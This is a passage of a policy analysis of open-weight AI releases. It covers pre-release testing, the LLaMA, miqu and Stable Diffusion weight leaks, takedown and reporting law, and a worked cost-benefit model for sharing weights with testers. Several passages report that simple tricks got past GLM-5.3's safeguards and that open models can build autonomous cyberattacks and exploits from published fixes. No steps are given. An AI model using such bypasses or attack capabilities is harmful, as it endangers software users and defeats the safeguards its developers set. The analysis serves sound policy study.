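Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer, but the developer usually has to start training again. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, repeating the 2.1 million chip-hours that went into the larger gpt-oss would cost about $4.2 million and delay the release by much more than three weeks. The filtering might not work, either. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini,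 which had no such halving. Scale AI found that Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had also filtered its training data, still held some information useful for harmful predictions, although the predictions were too unreliable to misuse easily.

Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing everything on a subject, so these results don't rule out stricter filtering. They do suggest that a developer should decide on filtering, and test it on small models, before the main training begins, because a bad result two weeks before launch comes too late to change the training data.

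Offering the model through an interface first lets the company withdraw it if people misuse it, and still publish the weights later. Thinking Machines believes its middle stage, hosted fine-tuning, would give users most of the benefits of open weights. Those who need to run the model on their own machines, perhaps because their data is confidential, would have to wait. The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next, but says it will publish more detailed criteria.

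The developer can also keep the model closed permanently, or publish only a smaller version. OpenAI concentrated its fine-tuning on the larger gpt-oss model because it was the more capable of the two. If that model had failed, OpenAI could have tested the smaller one in the same way and considered releasing it alone.

There is no documentation that outside tests changed the published weights of gpt-oss or Inkling. OpenAI changed its study in response to its reviewers but doesn't report changing the model. The reviewers may have contributed to the July delay. The release came 17 business days after Altman's announcement, which was enough time for recommendations that had to fit into 14, but neither OpenAI nor METR has published the review dates. Thinking Machines says that it "applied mitigations" before releasing Inkling, but not what they were or whether an outsider prompted them.

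Other developers may have changed or abandoned an open-weight model after outside tests without disclosing it. Abandoned models are especially unlikely to appear in the public record, since developers would have little reason to announce them.

### Comparing each model with the last

Both developers justified their releases partly by pointing to models that people could already download. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this makes the standard a "moving target". If a new model is acceptable whenever it is about as dangerous as the last, models can become steadily more dangerous without any developer failing its own standard. For example, if each release scored 3 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best model before it, each developer could fairly call the difference small, but after ten releases the score would have risen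 by 30 points.

Gpt-oss looked like less of an advance because competing models came out while OpenAI was still testing it. At first, OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were competitive with its fine-tuned model. This supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

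Developers can also use open models to train new ones. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI used its own framework and had no external oversight. The claim about oversight is slightly too strong, because three outsiders reviewed the method. But none of them had a say in the release, and the threshold the model had to stay below was secret. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

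The developers partly accept the objection. Wallace and colleagues say that a developer should also consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps by open models could add up to a dangerous level of risk. OpenAI applied such a limit when it required gpt-oss to stay below "High". Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of adapting it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the best ones.

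Developers have a good reason to compare a model with its rivals. If people can already download something equally dangerous, keeping one more model private protects almost nobody. This argument is strong for a developer that is clearly behind, but much weaker for one slightly ahead, because the next developer can then point to that model to justify releasing its own.

An absolute limit answers the objection only if the developer keeps to it when its rivals don't. Thinking Machines has not published such a limit. OpenAI has, but its limit may already be hard to reconcile with comparing new models with those already available. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If so, some open-weight models had probably reached a similar level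 by the summer of 2026. A developer with a new model at that level could truthfully say that it added little risk, but would still have to hold it back under a rule like OpenAI's.

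## What developers did after a leak and what followed

No developer whose weights leaked through recipients got the files back. Meta invoked copyright law, and Mistral's chief executive asked for attribution. Stability AI staff commented publicly on the leak of SDXL 0.9, and the company released the finished version about three weeks later.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta kept its application scheme open. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness", and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the company would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. This made sense for LLaMA itself because the weights were already public. Another approved copy added almost no risk, and closing the scheme would have hurt only honest applicants.

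Meta also tried to remove the copies it could find. Within days of the leak, it asked for the removal of a copy that a user had published. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, then warned people against uploading the weights. On 20 March 2023, a contractor working for Meta (2023) wrote to GitHub about llama-dl, Shawn Presser's repository, which contained a script for downloading the weights because they were far too large to store there. Meta alleged that most of the other users' copies of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

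Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, responded to the leak by commenting on the Hugging Face page where "Miqu Dev" had posted the model, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The page was still up when VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* came out. When Mensch publicly confirmed the leak, he also promoted the company's newer work, saying that Mistral had made good progress since and telling readers to "stay tuned". Joking about the leak made sense because the model was old, the company had a better one coming, and a public quarrel with hobbyists would have annoyed the people who were recommending Mistral's other models.

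### Why takedowns did not bring the files back

Takedown notices work on companies that host pages, so Meta's notice could not remove the LLaMA torrent, which had no such host. By 20 March, the model had been circulating for 17 days, and enthusiasts were already running it on laptops. The notice made the weights a little harder for casual users to find, which may be all Meta expected.

The procedure also doesn't settle who is right. Under the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that promptly removes material after a valid notice protects itself from liability, so it has a strong incentive to remove the material without judging the dispute. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains the process for both sides. To keep the weights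 offline after a counter-notice, a developer must therefore be ready to argue in court that it holds copyright in them.

A developer that sends a copyright takedown notice over leaked weights might lose if someone contests it. Copyright protects expression that people create. In training, people choose the data, the model's structure and the settings, and a program then calculates billions of numbers that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Someone contesting a notice could argue that those numbers are functional and express nothing, and that any expression they contain came from the people who wrote the training text. The developer could answer that its choices involved enough judgement to qualify for copyright, as the choices behind a database sometimes do. Mistral would have had an extra problem with miqu, because it retrained the model from Llama 2, and any copyright in Llama 2 would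 belong to Meta.

Trade-secret law can protect weights regardless of who wrote them, but only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Meta had emailed links to approved applicants around the world, and a court might have questioned whether its precautions were enough. Protection also tends to end once a secret is widely known, at least against people who had no part in the leak. The developer's clearest claim is therefore usually against the recipient who broke the agreement, if the developer can identify them.

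### The senators' letter

The strongest official reaction came three months after the LLaMA leak. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked nine questions, several with multiple parts, and gave Meta nine days to reply. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office, contains the whole letter.

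They accepted that access to full models lets researchers do work that isn't possible on closed systems. But they complained that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely, and that it seemed to have made no serious assessment of what would happen if it did. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosted access instead of sending out files. Some of the answers would have been very useful to anyone studying leaks. The number of approved researchers, for example, would allow at least a rough estimate of the leak rate per copy.

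Their evidence of harm was weaker. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. But Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything, and the model behaved the same way for approved researchers as for everyone else.

Meta does not seem to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press but told a staff meeting that week that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was meant to press companies to close their models without passing a law. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans to let businesses use the next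 version, and Meta still released Llama 2 with open weights in July.

### What a developer can do today

A developer that finds a suspicious file should first act privately. It should compare the file with its own records, close accounts, cancel any download links that still work, and stop sending out copies until it knows which recipient was responsible. It can confirm an exact match in minutes. A quantised copy takes longer because none of its numbers exactly match the originals, but the developer can still compare the weights or look for its identifying mark.

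Mistral confirmed the miqu leak, which ended the rumour that the company had leaked the model itself and let Mensch describe it as old before others made too much of it. Meta refused to discuss whether the LLaMA files were genuine, but gained little because outsiders with official copies had matched them within days. Silence is more useful when nobody can make that comparison, as with a closed model, but the developer must also stay silent about suspected hoaxes such as Numbat. Developers should decide whether to adopt that policy before a leak happens.

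Falsely denying a theft of model weights could violate California's SB 53 (discussed below), which prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Declining to comment probably wouldn't violate it.

**Warnings about altered copies.** Within days of the miqu leak, someone had converted the quantised files into an unquantised version, which Maxime Labonne recommended to his followers. The conversion can't restore the precision lost in quantisation, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune. This alteration seems to have been harmless, but a stranger who repackages a leaked model can also train it to misbehave or bundle it with malware. The developer can warn people about this, and after an official release it can publish checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files. If anyone alters a file, its checksum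 changes.

**Publish early or withhold.** If a developer had planned to publish the model anyway, a leak is a poor reason to skip the remaining tests unless they are trivial. An early official release would give people documentation, a licence and the latest fixes, and most of them would probably drop the leaked copy. But a leaked file mainly reaches enthusiasts and people with a particular reason to want it, while an official release also reaches businesses and the people who use their products. The tests can still improve what those users get. Testing is useful even if the developer then decides not to publish, because somebody needs to know what the leaked model can do.

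A developer has worse options when a closed model leaks. It should assume that someone is running the model without filters, and warn the people most exposed. If the model is good at finding software flaws, those people are the companies whose software it can be used to attack, and they need the warning early enough to fix their software.

### Duties to report a leak

Some of those warnings are now a legal matter, most directly in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories report to the EU's AI Office any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk, expressly including the exfiltration of weights. They have five days from when they learn or reasonably suspect that the model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every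 four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years. A serious incident is also a reason to revise its published assessment of the model's risks.

It's less clear whether this covers a tester who already had the file and posted it online. "Exfiltration" fits theft better, and a tester can leak the file without any computer system failing. A cautious developer would report both thefts and leaks by testers. The five-day limit doesn't apply to companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, but the EU's AI Act still requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay.

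American state laws are much narrower. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

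| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Report | No duty to report under the weights clause | No duty to report under the weights clause |
| Stolen weights, someone hurt | Report | Report | Report |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 2 days if the model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours | 24 hours |
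| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Because of its injury condition, the American duty is almost useless for the leaks described so far. The intruders who reached incomplete weights at Fireworks AI are not reported to have hurt anyone. If somebody used a stolen model in an attack two years later, the clause would apply only once the developer had learned of the attack and connected it to the theft. The duty covers harm from a catastrophic risk separately, but also only after the harm has occurred.

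The state laws also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from transfer "by internal or external parties". In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can send a copy to testers without first publishing the report that a launch requires. Only the developer has a duty to report incidents, so a tester who loses a copy doesn't have to tell the state, though both laws provide a channel for reports from the public.

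Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The incidents it covers include "certain unauthorized access" to frontier weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It adds a yearly independent audit of the largest developers from 2028, which might reveal that a company protects its weights less well than it claims in its framework.

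None of this will add much to the public record of leaks. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a records request, and that the state may redact what companies call trade secrets even from the copies it gives legislators. The public will get yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require a report but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. For a leak through a tester, the evidence would be download logs and lists of who had access, and a routine clean-up could delete those before anyone asked for them.

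### What people did with LLaMA

The effects of a leak are best judged against what would have happened if the weights had stayed with the people the developer approved. Without the LLaMA leak, Meta would still have sent the files to its approved researchers, rival models would still have appeared, and Meta might have published the next version anyway.

People got the model running on ordinary machines surprisingly quickly. When it leaked, Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using it. By about mid-March, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*, someone had the largest version running on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. The programmer Simon Willison had the 13-billion-weight version running on a MacBook Pro with 64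 GB of memory.

At 16 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 GB, more than any A100 GPU can hold. At 4 bits it needs about 33 GB, and the 13-billion-parameter version needs under 7 GB. The smaller model mattered because Meta had reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on many tests.

Any approved researcher could have done the same work and shared the software without the leak. But a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop is of little use to someone still waiting for Meta to approve their access, and the leak let many more people try the software, report faults and improve it. This is probably the best argument that the leak had a real benefit, though nobody has measured it.

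The models that people built on LLaMA are hard to credit to the leak. Researchers at Stanford University, who had authorised access to LLaMA, made the best-known early one, Alpaca, by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, and soon withdrew the public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators cited that withdrawal as an example of what could go wrong after the leak, but it would have happened without the leak.

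Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot called BasedGPT from the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's model. Users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that he had downloaded the model legitimately. If he was right, the case counts against Meta's vetting and is unrelated to the torrent.

*Runaway LLaMA* contrasts conscientious researchers such as the Stanford group, who kept to Meta's terms, with people who didn't care about the terms and could do as they liked with the leaked file. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, similarly told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

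### Whether the LLaMA leak did harm

Some experts expected harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that each widely available model gave someone another chance to find a dangerous ability nobody had noticed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI, responded to such warnings in general, saying that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but there were no documented cases.

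Three months later, the senators gave only one example of an actual use of LLaMA apart from Alpaca. People had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automated conversations on the dating service Tinder. This was a real but minor deception, and the senators did not say whether those people had used a leaked copy.

The lack of examples is not strong evidence that nothing happened. A spam message doesn't show which model wrote it, and the police and email companies that investigate fraud have little reason to find out, so harm from LLaMA could have been fairly common without anyone recording it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built anti-spam systems and was then running the AI company Together, argued that spammers wouldn't bother with it because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. He knew the subject, but his company was also building open models and stood to lose from restrictions on them.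 His argument also applies better to bulk spam than to the personalised kind Ladish had in mind, where the main expense is writing each message by hand.

Anyone who used the leaked copy for fraud would already have had alternatives. In March 2023 they could download BLOOM or GPT-NeoX-20B, although both were weaker, or try to persuade ChatGPT to help. By early June the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a 40-billion-weight model that Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered even better than LLaMA. He thought that it "wouldn't have made much difference" to the spread of language models whether Meta had released LLaMA or not. On that view, the leak gave the public a model of this quality about three months early, or more than four months early if the comparison is with Llama 2.

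One weakness of this way of counting is that the later releases may have resulted from the leak. Meta saw thousands of people use LLaMA and build on it, then made the next version free for businesses. It had favoured open research for years and might have done so anyway. But if the leak tipped the decision, its effects, good and bad, were much larger than a few months' head start. No public evidence settles whether it did.

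Biderman predicted that leaks would also damage trust between companies and academics and "make it harder for people to release things". Meta, at least, released its models more openly afterward. Other companies may have decided because of the leak never to send weights to a university, but they would have had no reason to announce it.

### Celebrities and Stable Diffusion

After the first leak, 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities without their consent. This is the clearest harm on record, and no comparison with other models makes it acceptable. The AI Incident Database entry on the fakes does not include even a rough count of the images.

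Yet the leak made little difference to how many people could do this. Stability AI published the same model about five days later, and then anybody with a gaming computer could make the same kind of picture. If people had misused the model at a steady rate over its first year, those five days would account for about 1.4% of that year's misuse. The real share is probably smaller, since few people had the file in those first days.

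Almost all of the harm of this kind therefore came from the decision to publish. The leak mattered as a warning, because for a few days Stability AI could see what some strangers did with the model unsupervised and still had time to postpone the release. It went ahead, and whether anyone at the company considered waiting isn't public. A developer in the same position now should treat what people do with a leaked copy as a test result, even though nobody planned the test.

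### Miqu's scores and use

People's enthusiasm for miqu is much better documented than any effect of the leak. The Decoder reported that in one test it beat every language model except GPT-4. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of discussions on hobbyists' chat servers, gives it a score of 74 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges people's emotions. The digest is a poor source. It states that Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, confirmed the results, but the post in which he admitted the leak contains no scores. The digest's headline also goes further than he did in identifying the model.

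The same digest gives some idea of how people used miqu. They praised how well it followed instructions, compared settings for making its text more varied, and discussed converting it to higher precision. Role-play with chatbots was popular on the same servers. Labonne thought that fine-tuned versions might beat GPT-4 "pretty soon", but there is no sign that any did. Nobody seems to have documented misuse of miqu either, though again some could have gone unnoticed because text can't always be traced to a model.

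Those hobbyists already had Mixtral, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, including a version with 70 billion weights, the same size as miqu. So the leak gave them a somewhat better model than Mixtral to run at home for less than three months. Businesses gained even less, because miqu had no public license and building a product on it would have been a legal risk.

Any loss to Mistral is also hard to find. Mistral says it launched Mistral Large, its next flagship, on 26 February 2024, about four weeks after the leak, and raised a new round of investment in June. Investors evidently did not think the leak had ruined the company. Some customers may have run miqu for free instead of paying for Mistral Medium, but few were both willing to use a stolen file and able to run a model of this size. The result might have been very different if the customer's employee had leaked the newest model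 instead of an old one.

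## Weighing the value of testing against the risk of a leak

Mistral lost little from the miqu leak because the model was old and a better one was about to replace it. A developer that sends testers its newest model could lose more. The public record doesn't include a leak rate, so the developer has to guess the odds, but it can still work out what its guesses imply. Every input in the calculation below is an assumption, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

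### Sending out copies

If each recipient of the weights independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with four recipients (1 − 0.995⁴) and about 39% with 100.

Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that would do 100 units of harm if nobody fixed it. If tests that go deeper than prompting catch half of such flaws in time, they prevent 10% × 50% × 100 = 5 units of harm on average. A leak during testing would give strangers the unfixed model, so assume that it cancels the whole benefit. With four recipients, the chance of no leak is 98%, so testing prevents 4.9 units of harm on average.

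If the developer was already going to publish the weights, a leak adds only the harm done before the planned release, say 1 unit. Sharing with four recipients then adds 0.02 units of expected harm and prevents 4.9, so it is clearly worthwhile. Even with 100 recipients, sharing adds 0.4 units and prevents 3.0.

If the developer planned to keep the model closed, a leak makes it public permanently. Sharing with four testers is worthwhile only if the harm from a leak would be less than about 245 units (4.9 ÷ 0.02). With 100 recipients, the limit falls to about 8. A developer that considers a leak as bad as one serious flaw (100 units) should therefore be willing to send copies to four testers but not to 100.

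Extra testers may also find extra flaws. If a leak would do 100 units of harm, a fifth tester adds about half a unit of expected harm. Each additional percentage point of flaws caught prevents 0.1 units, so the fifth tester would have to raise the share of flaws caught from 50% to about 55% to offset the added risk. A specialist in a subject that no other tester covers might manage that, but one more general tester probably wouldn't.

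### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

So far this section has compared sending copies with doing no deep testing, but developers can usually offer hosted access instead. Suppose hosting cuts each tester's chance of causing a leak from 0.5% to 0.05%, but testers catch 45% of flaws instead of 50% because they depend on the developer's tools.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Expected saving | Testing pays if a leak costs less than |
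|---|---|---|---|
| 4 copies | 2.0% | 4.9 units | About 245 units |
| 100 copies | 39% | 3.0 units | About 8 units |
| 4 hosted testers | 0.2% | 4.5 units | About 2,250 units |
| 100 hosted testers | 4.9% | 4.3 units | About 88 units |

Sending the four copies saves 0.4 units more than hosting but raises the chance of a leak by 1.8 percentage points. It is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from a leak would be less than about 23 units. For a closed model, the option of hosting lowers this limit to less than a tenth of what it would be without that option. If the hosted tools were as good as a copy, sending a copy would not be worthwhile however small the loss from a leak.

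For a model about to be published, sharing copies of the weights still has a small advantage of about 0.4 units, which the testers' hardware and security costs could easily cancel.

The limit for sending copies depends heavily on the quality of the hosted tools. If the developer offers only a chat window, and testers catch 25% of flaws instead of 45%, the limit rises from 23 units to about 135. A developer that wants to avoid sending out its weights therefore has a good reason to build fine-tuning and access to the model's internals into its own service.

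### Which guesses matter most

The limit is roughly the saving divided by the chance of a leak. Halving the chance of a flaw, the share of flaws caught or the harm of a flaw halves the limit, and doubling the number of recipients nearly halves it. The inputs that could be wrong by the largest factor therefore matter most.

The leak rate is the most uncertain of these estimates. At 0.05% per recipient, the limit for four copies is about 2,500 units, and at 5% it is about 22. The public record doesn't rule out either figure for a careful tester. The chance of a serious flaw is almost as uncertain, since 1% would give a limit of about 25 and 50% a limit of over 1,200. The share of flaws caught matters much less, because even perfect tests would only double the limit.

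The harm from an unfixed flaw depends on whether the developer plans to release the weights. If a serious flaw turns up in a closed model after launch, the company can add a filter or go back to the previous version, so the harm might be 20 units instead of 100. The limit for four copies would drop to about 49. Testing before release prevents more harm when the weights will be public, and a leak also does the least harm in that case.

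However, a fix helps a published model only if the fix lasts. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. If users can undo the only available fix, the saving comes mainly from the developer's willingness to delay or cancel the release. A developer that would release the model regardless of what testers found should estimate the saving at well below 5 units.

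The assumption that a leak eliminates the saving matters much less. After a leak, the developer could still finish the tests and fix the official version. If the full saving of 5 units survived a leak, the limit would rise from 245 to about 252 for four copies, and from 8 to about 13 for 100 copies.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm from a leak also depends on what people can already download. If an open-weight model of the same ability comes out three months later, the leak gave attackers a three-month lead. Several groups measured this lag in 2026.

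Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026) used a similar index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to find when a closed model had first matched each open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the American institute, has its own tests, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one result.

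There are two main sources on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

| Source | Ability | Open model or period | Lag behind closed models |
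|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
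| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be more accurate for work that no benchmark covers.

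The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day each day and shrinks when someone releases a better one. It also depends on whose models are counted. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

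The gap hasn't closed steadily. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

### What a leak of a leading model would add

By these measurements, a leak of the best closed model would put the public about three to four months ahead in general ability and around half a year ahead in hacking. The lead would be somewhat longer for a model under test, because all these studies count from the day a closed model became publicly available, and testers get it earlier. A copy that leaked a month before launch would add a month to the lead. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores sooner with private models.

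In July, the best closed models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, the strongest open model in a comparison by UK AISI and CAISI. The two institutes tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. On UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

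These results are preliminary. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Open models have improved since then. On 29 September, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed rival, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

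Without Anthropic's filters, a leaked Claude model would be about as unprotected as GLM-5.3 and more capable.

Anthropic had used the interval to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If the model had leaked in April, attackers could have started looking for the same vulnerabilities at the same time, and defenders would have lost the months in which only they had the model. This is probably the best available description of the harm that a leak of a leading model would now do.

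Many attackers would gain nothing from the leak because cheaper models already do what they need. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. Someone who stole a leading model would also need the hardware to run it. Most of the extra harm would come from well-equipped attackers who want to do things that open models can't yet do.

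Spread over the 6.5-month gap, the limit of 245 units is about 38 units of extra harm a month, or one serious flaw every two and a half months. The limit of 23 units, which applies when the developer could host the tests instead, is about 3.5 units a month, or one serious flaw every two years or more. If a model can attack networks on its own, its developer would struggle to be confident that a leak would do so little harm.

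The American government has acted as if a leak would do serious harm. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the June restrictions on exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time.

The gap also suggests which closed models a developer could share with less worry. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 by the beginning of November. If a closed model weaker than these two leaked, it would add little general ability to what people could already download, though the developer would still have to check its hacking and biology abilities separately.

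### Positions on wider access and staged release

Much of the public argument about testing and open weights is a disagreement over these inputs, although participants rarely describe it that way.

Charnock and colleagues would use a higher estimate for the share of flaws caught and a lower one for the chance of a leak. They think outside testers are unlikely to leak a company's secrets, and that technical, legal and physical safeguards could manage the risk. Their best argument is that testers with little access and time miss dangerous abilities but can also overestimate them, because they can't rerun odd results or see how the developer ran its own tests. A false alarm can delay a harmless model, which the calculation doesn't count.

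Like Casper, Ezell and colleagues, they favor hosted access and don't ask developers to send out files. So the hosted rows of the table are the relevant ones, and their limit is so high that a leak of the weights hardly matters.

Charnock and colleagues also identify leaks of knowledge, which the calculation leaves out. A tester who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers even if the weights never leaked. Testers who work for several companies could accidentally carry technical secrets from one to another. Hosting the weights does not prevent either kind of leak.

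They also suggest, less convincingly, that the benefits of more access may outweigh the costs, because companies already invite outside testers without any law requiring it. But companies have mostly given these testers only black-box access for a week or so, which is little evidence of how they would weigh the costs and benefits of deeper access.

Thinking Machines would object to treating the harm from public availability as fixed, because the stages it proposes are meant to reduce that harm by giving defenders time to prepare. Defenders could first use the model through an interface to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals.

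This is a good argument for hosted access, since the weights don't leave the developer until the final step. The practical limit is time, as Thinking Machines partly acknowledges when it says that the stages have to move quickly. Open models are about half a year behind in hacking, so if a developer took a year over its stages, somebody else would publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. That was evidently too little time for the rest of the software industry. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could use fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users to work out how to attack people still running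 the old version. It succeeded against six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each, and the attacks only required the victim to load a web page.

Özcan and colleagues would dispute the 10% chance of a flaw. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, so a developer would have to treat a model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. They argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, because a model may cross a dangerous threshold and spread before anyone notices. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This weakens the case for caution by any single developer and is a reason to want common rules.

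### Positions on required testing and open weights

Anthropic asked for common rules in a statement in late July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. It said that it had never advocated banning open weights, and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. It wanted mandatory tests for risks in hacking, biology and alignment before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

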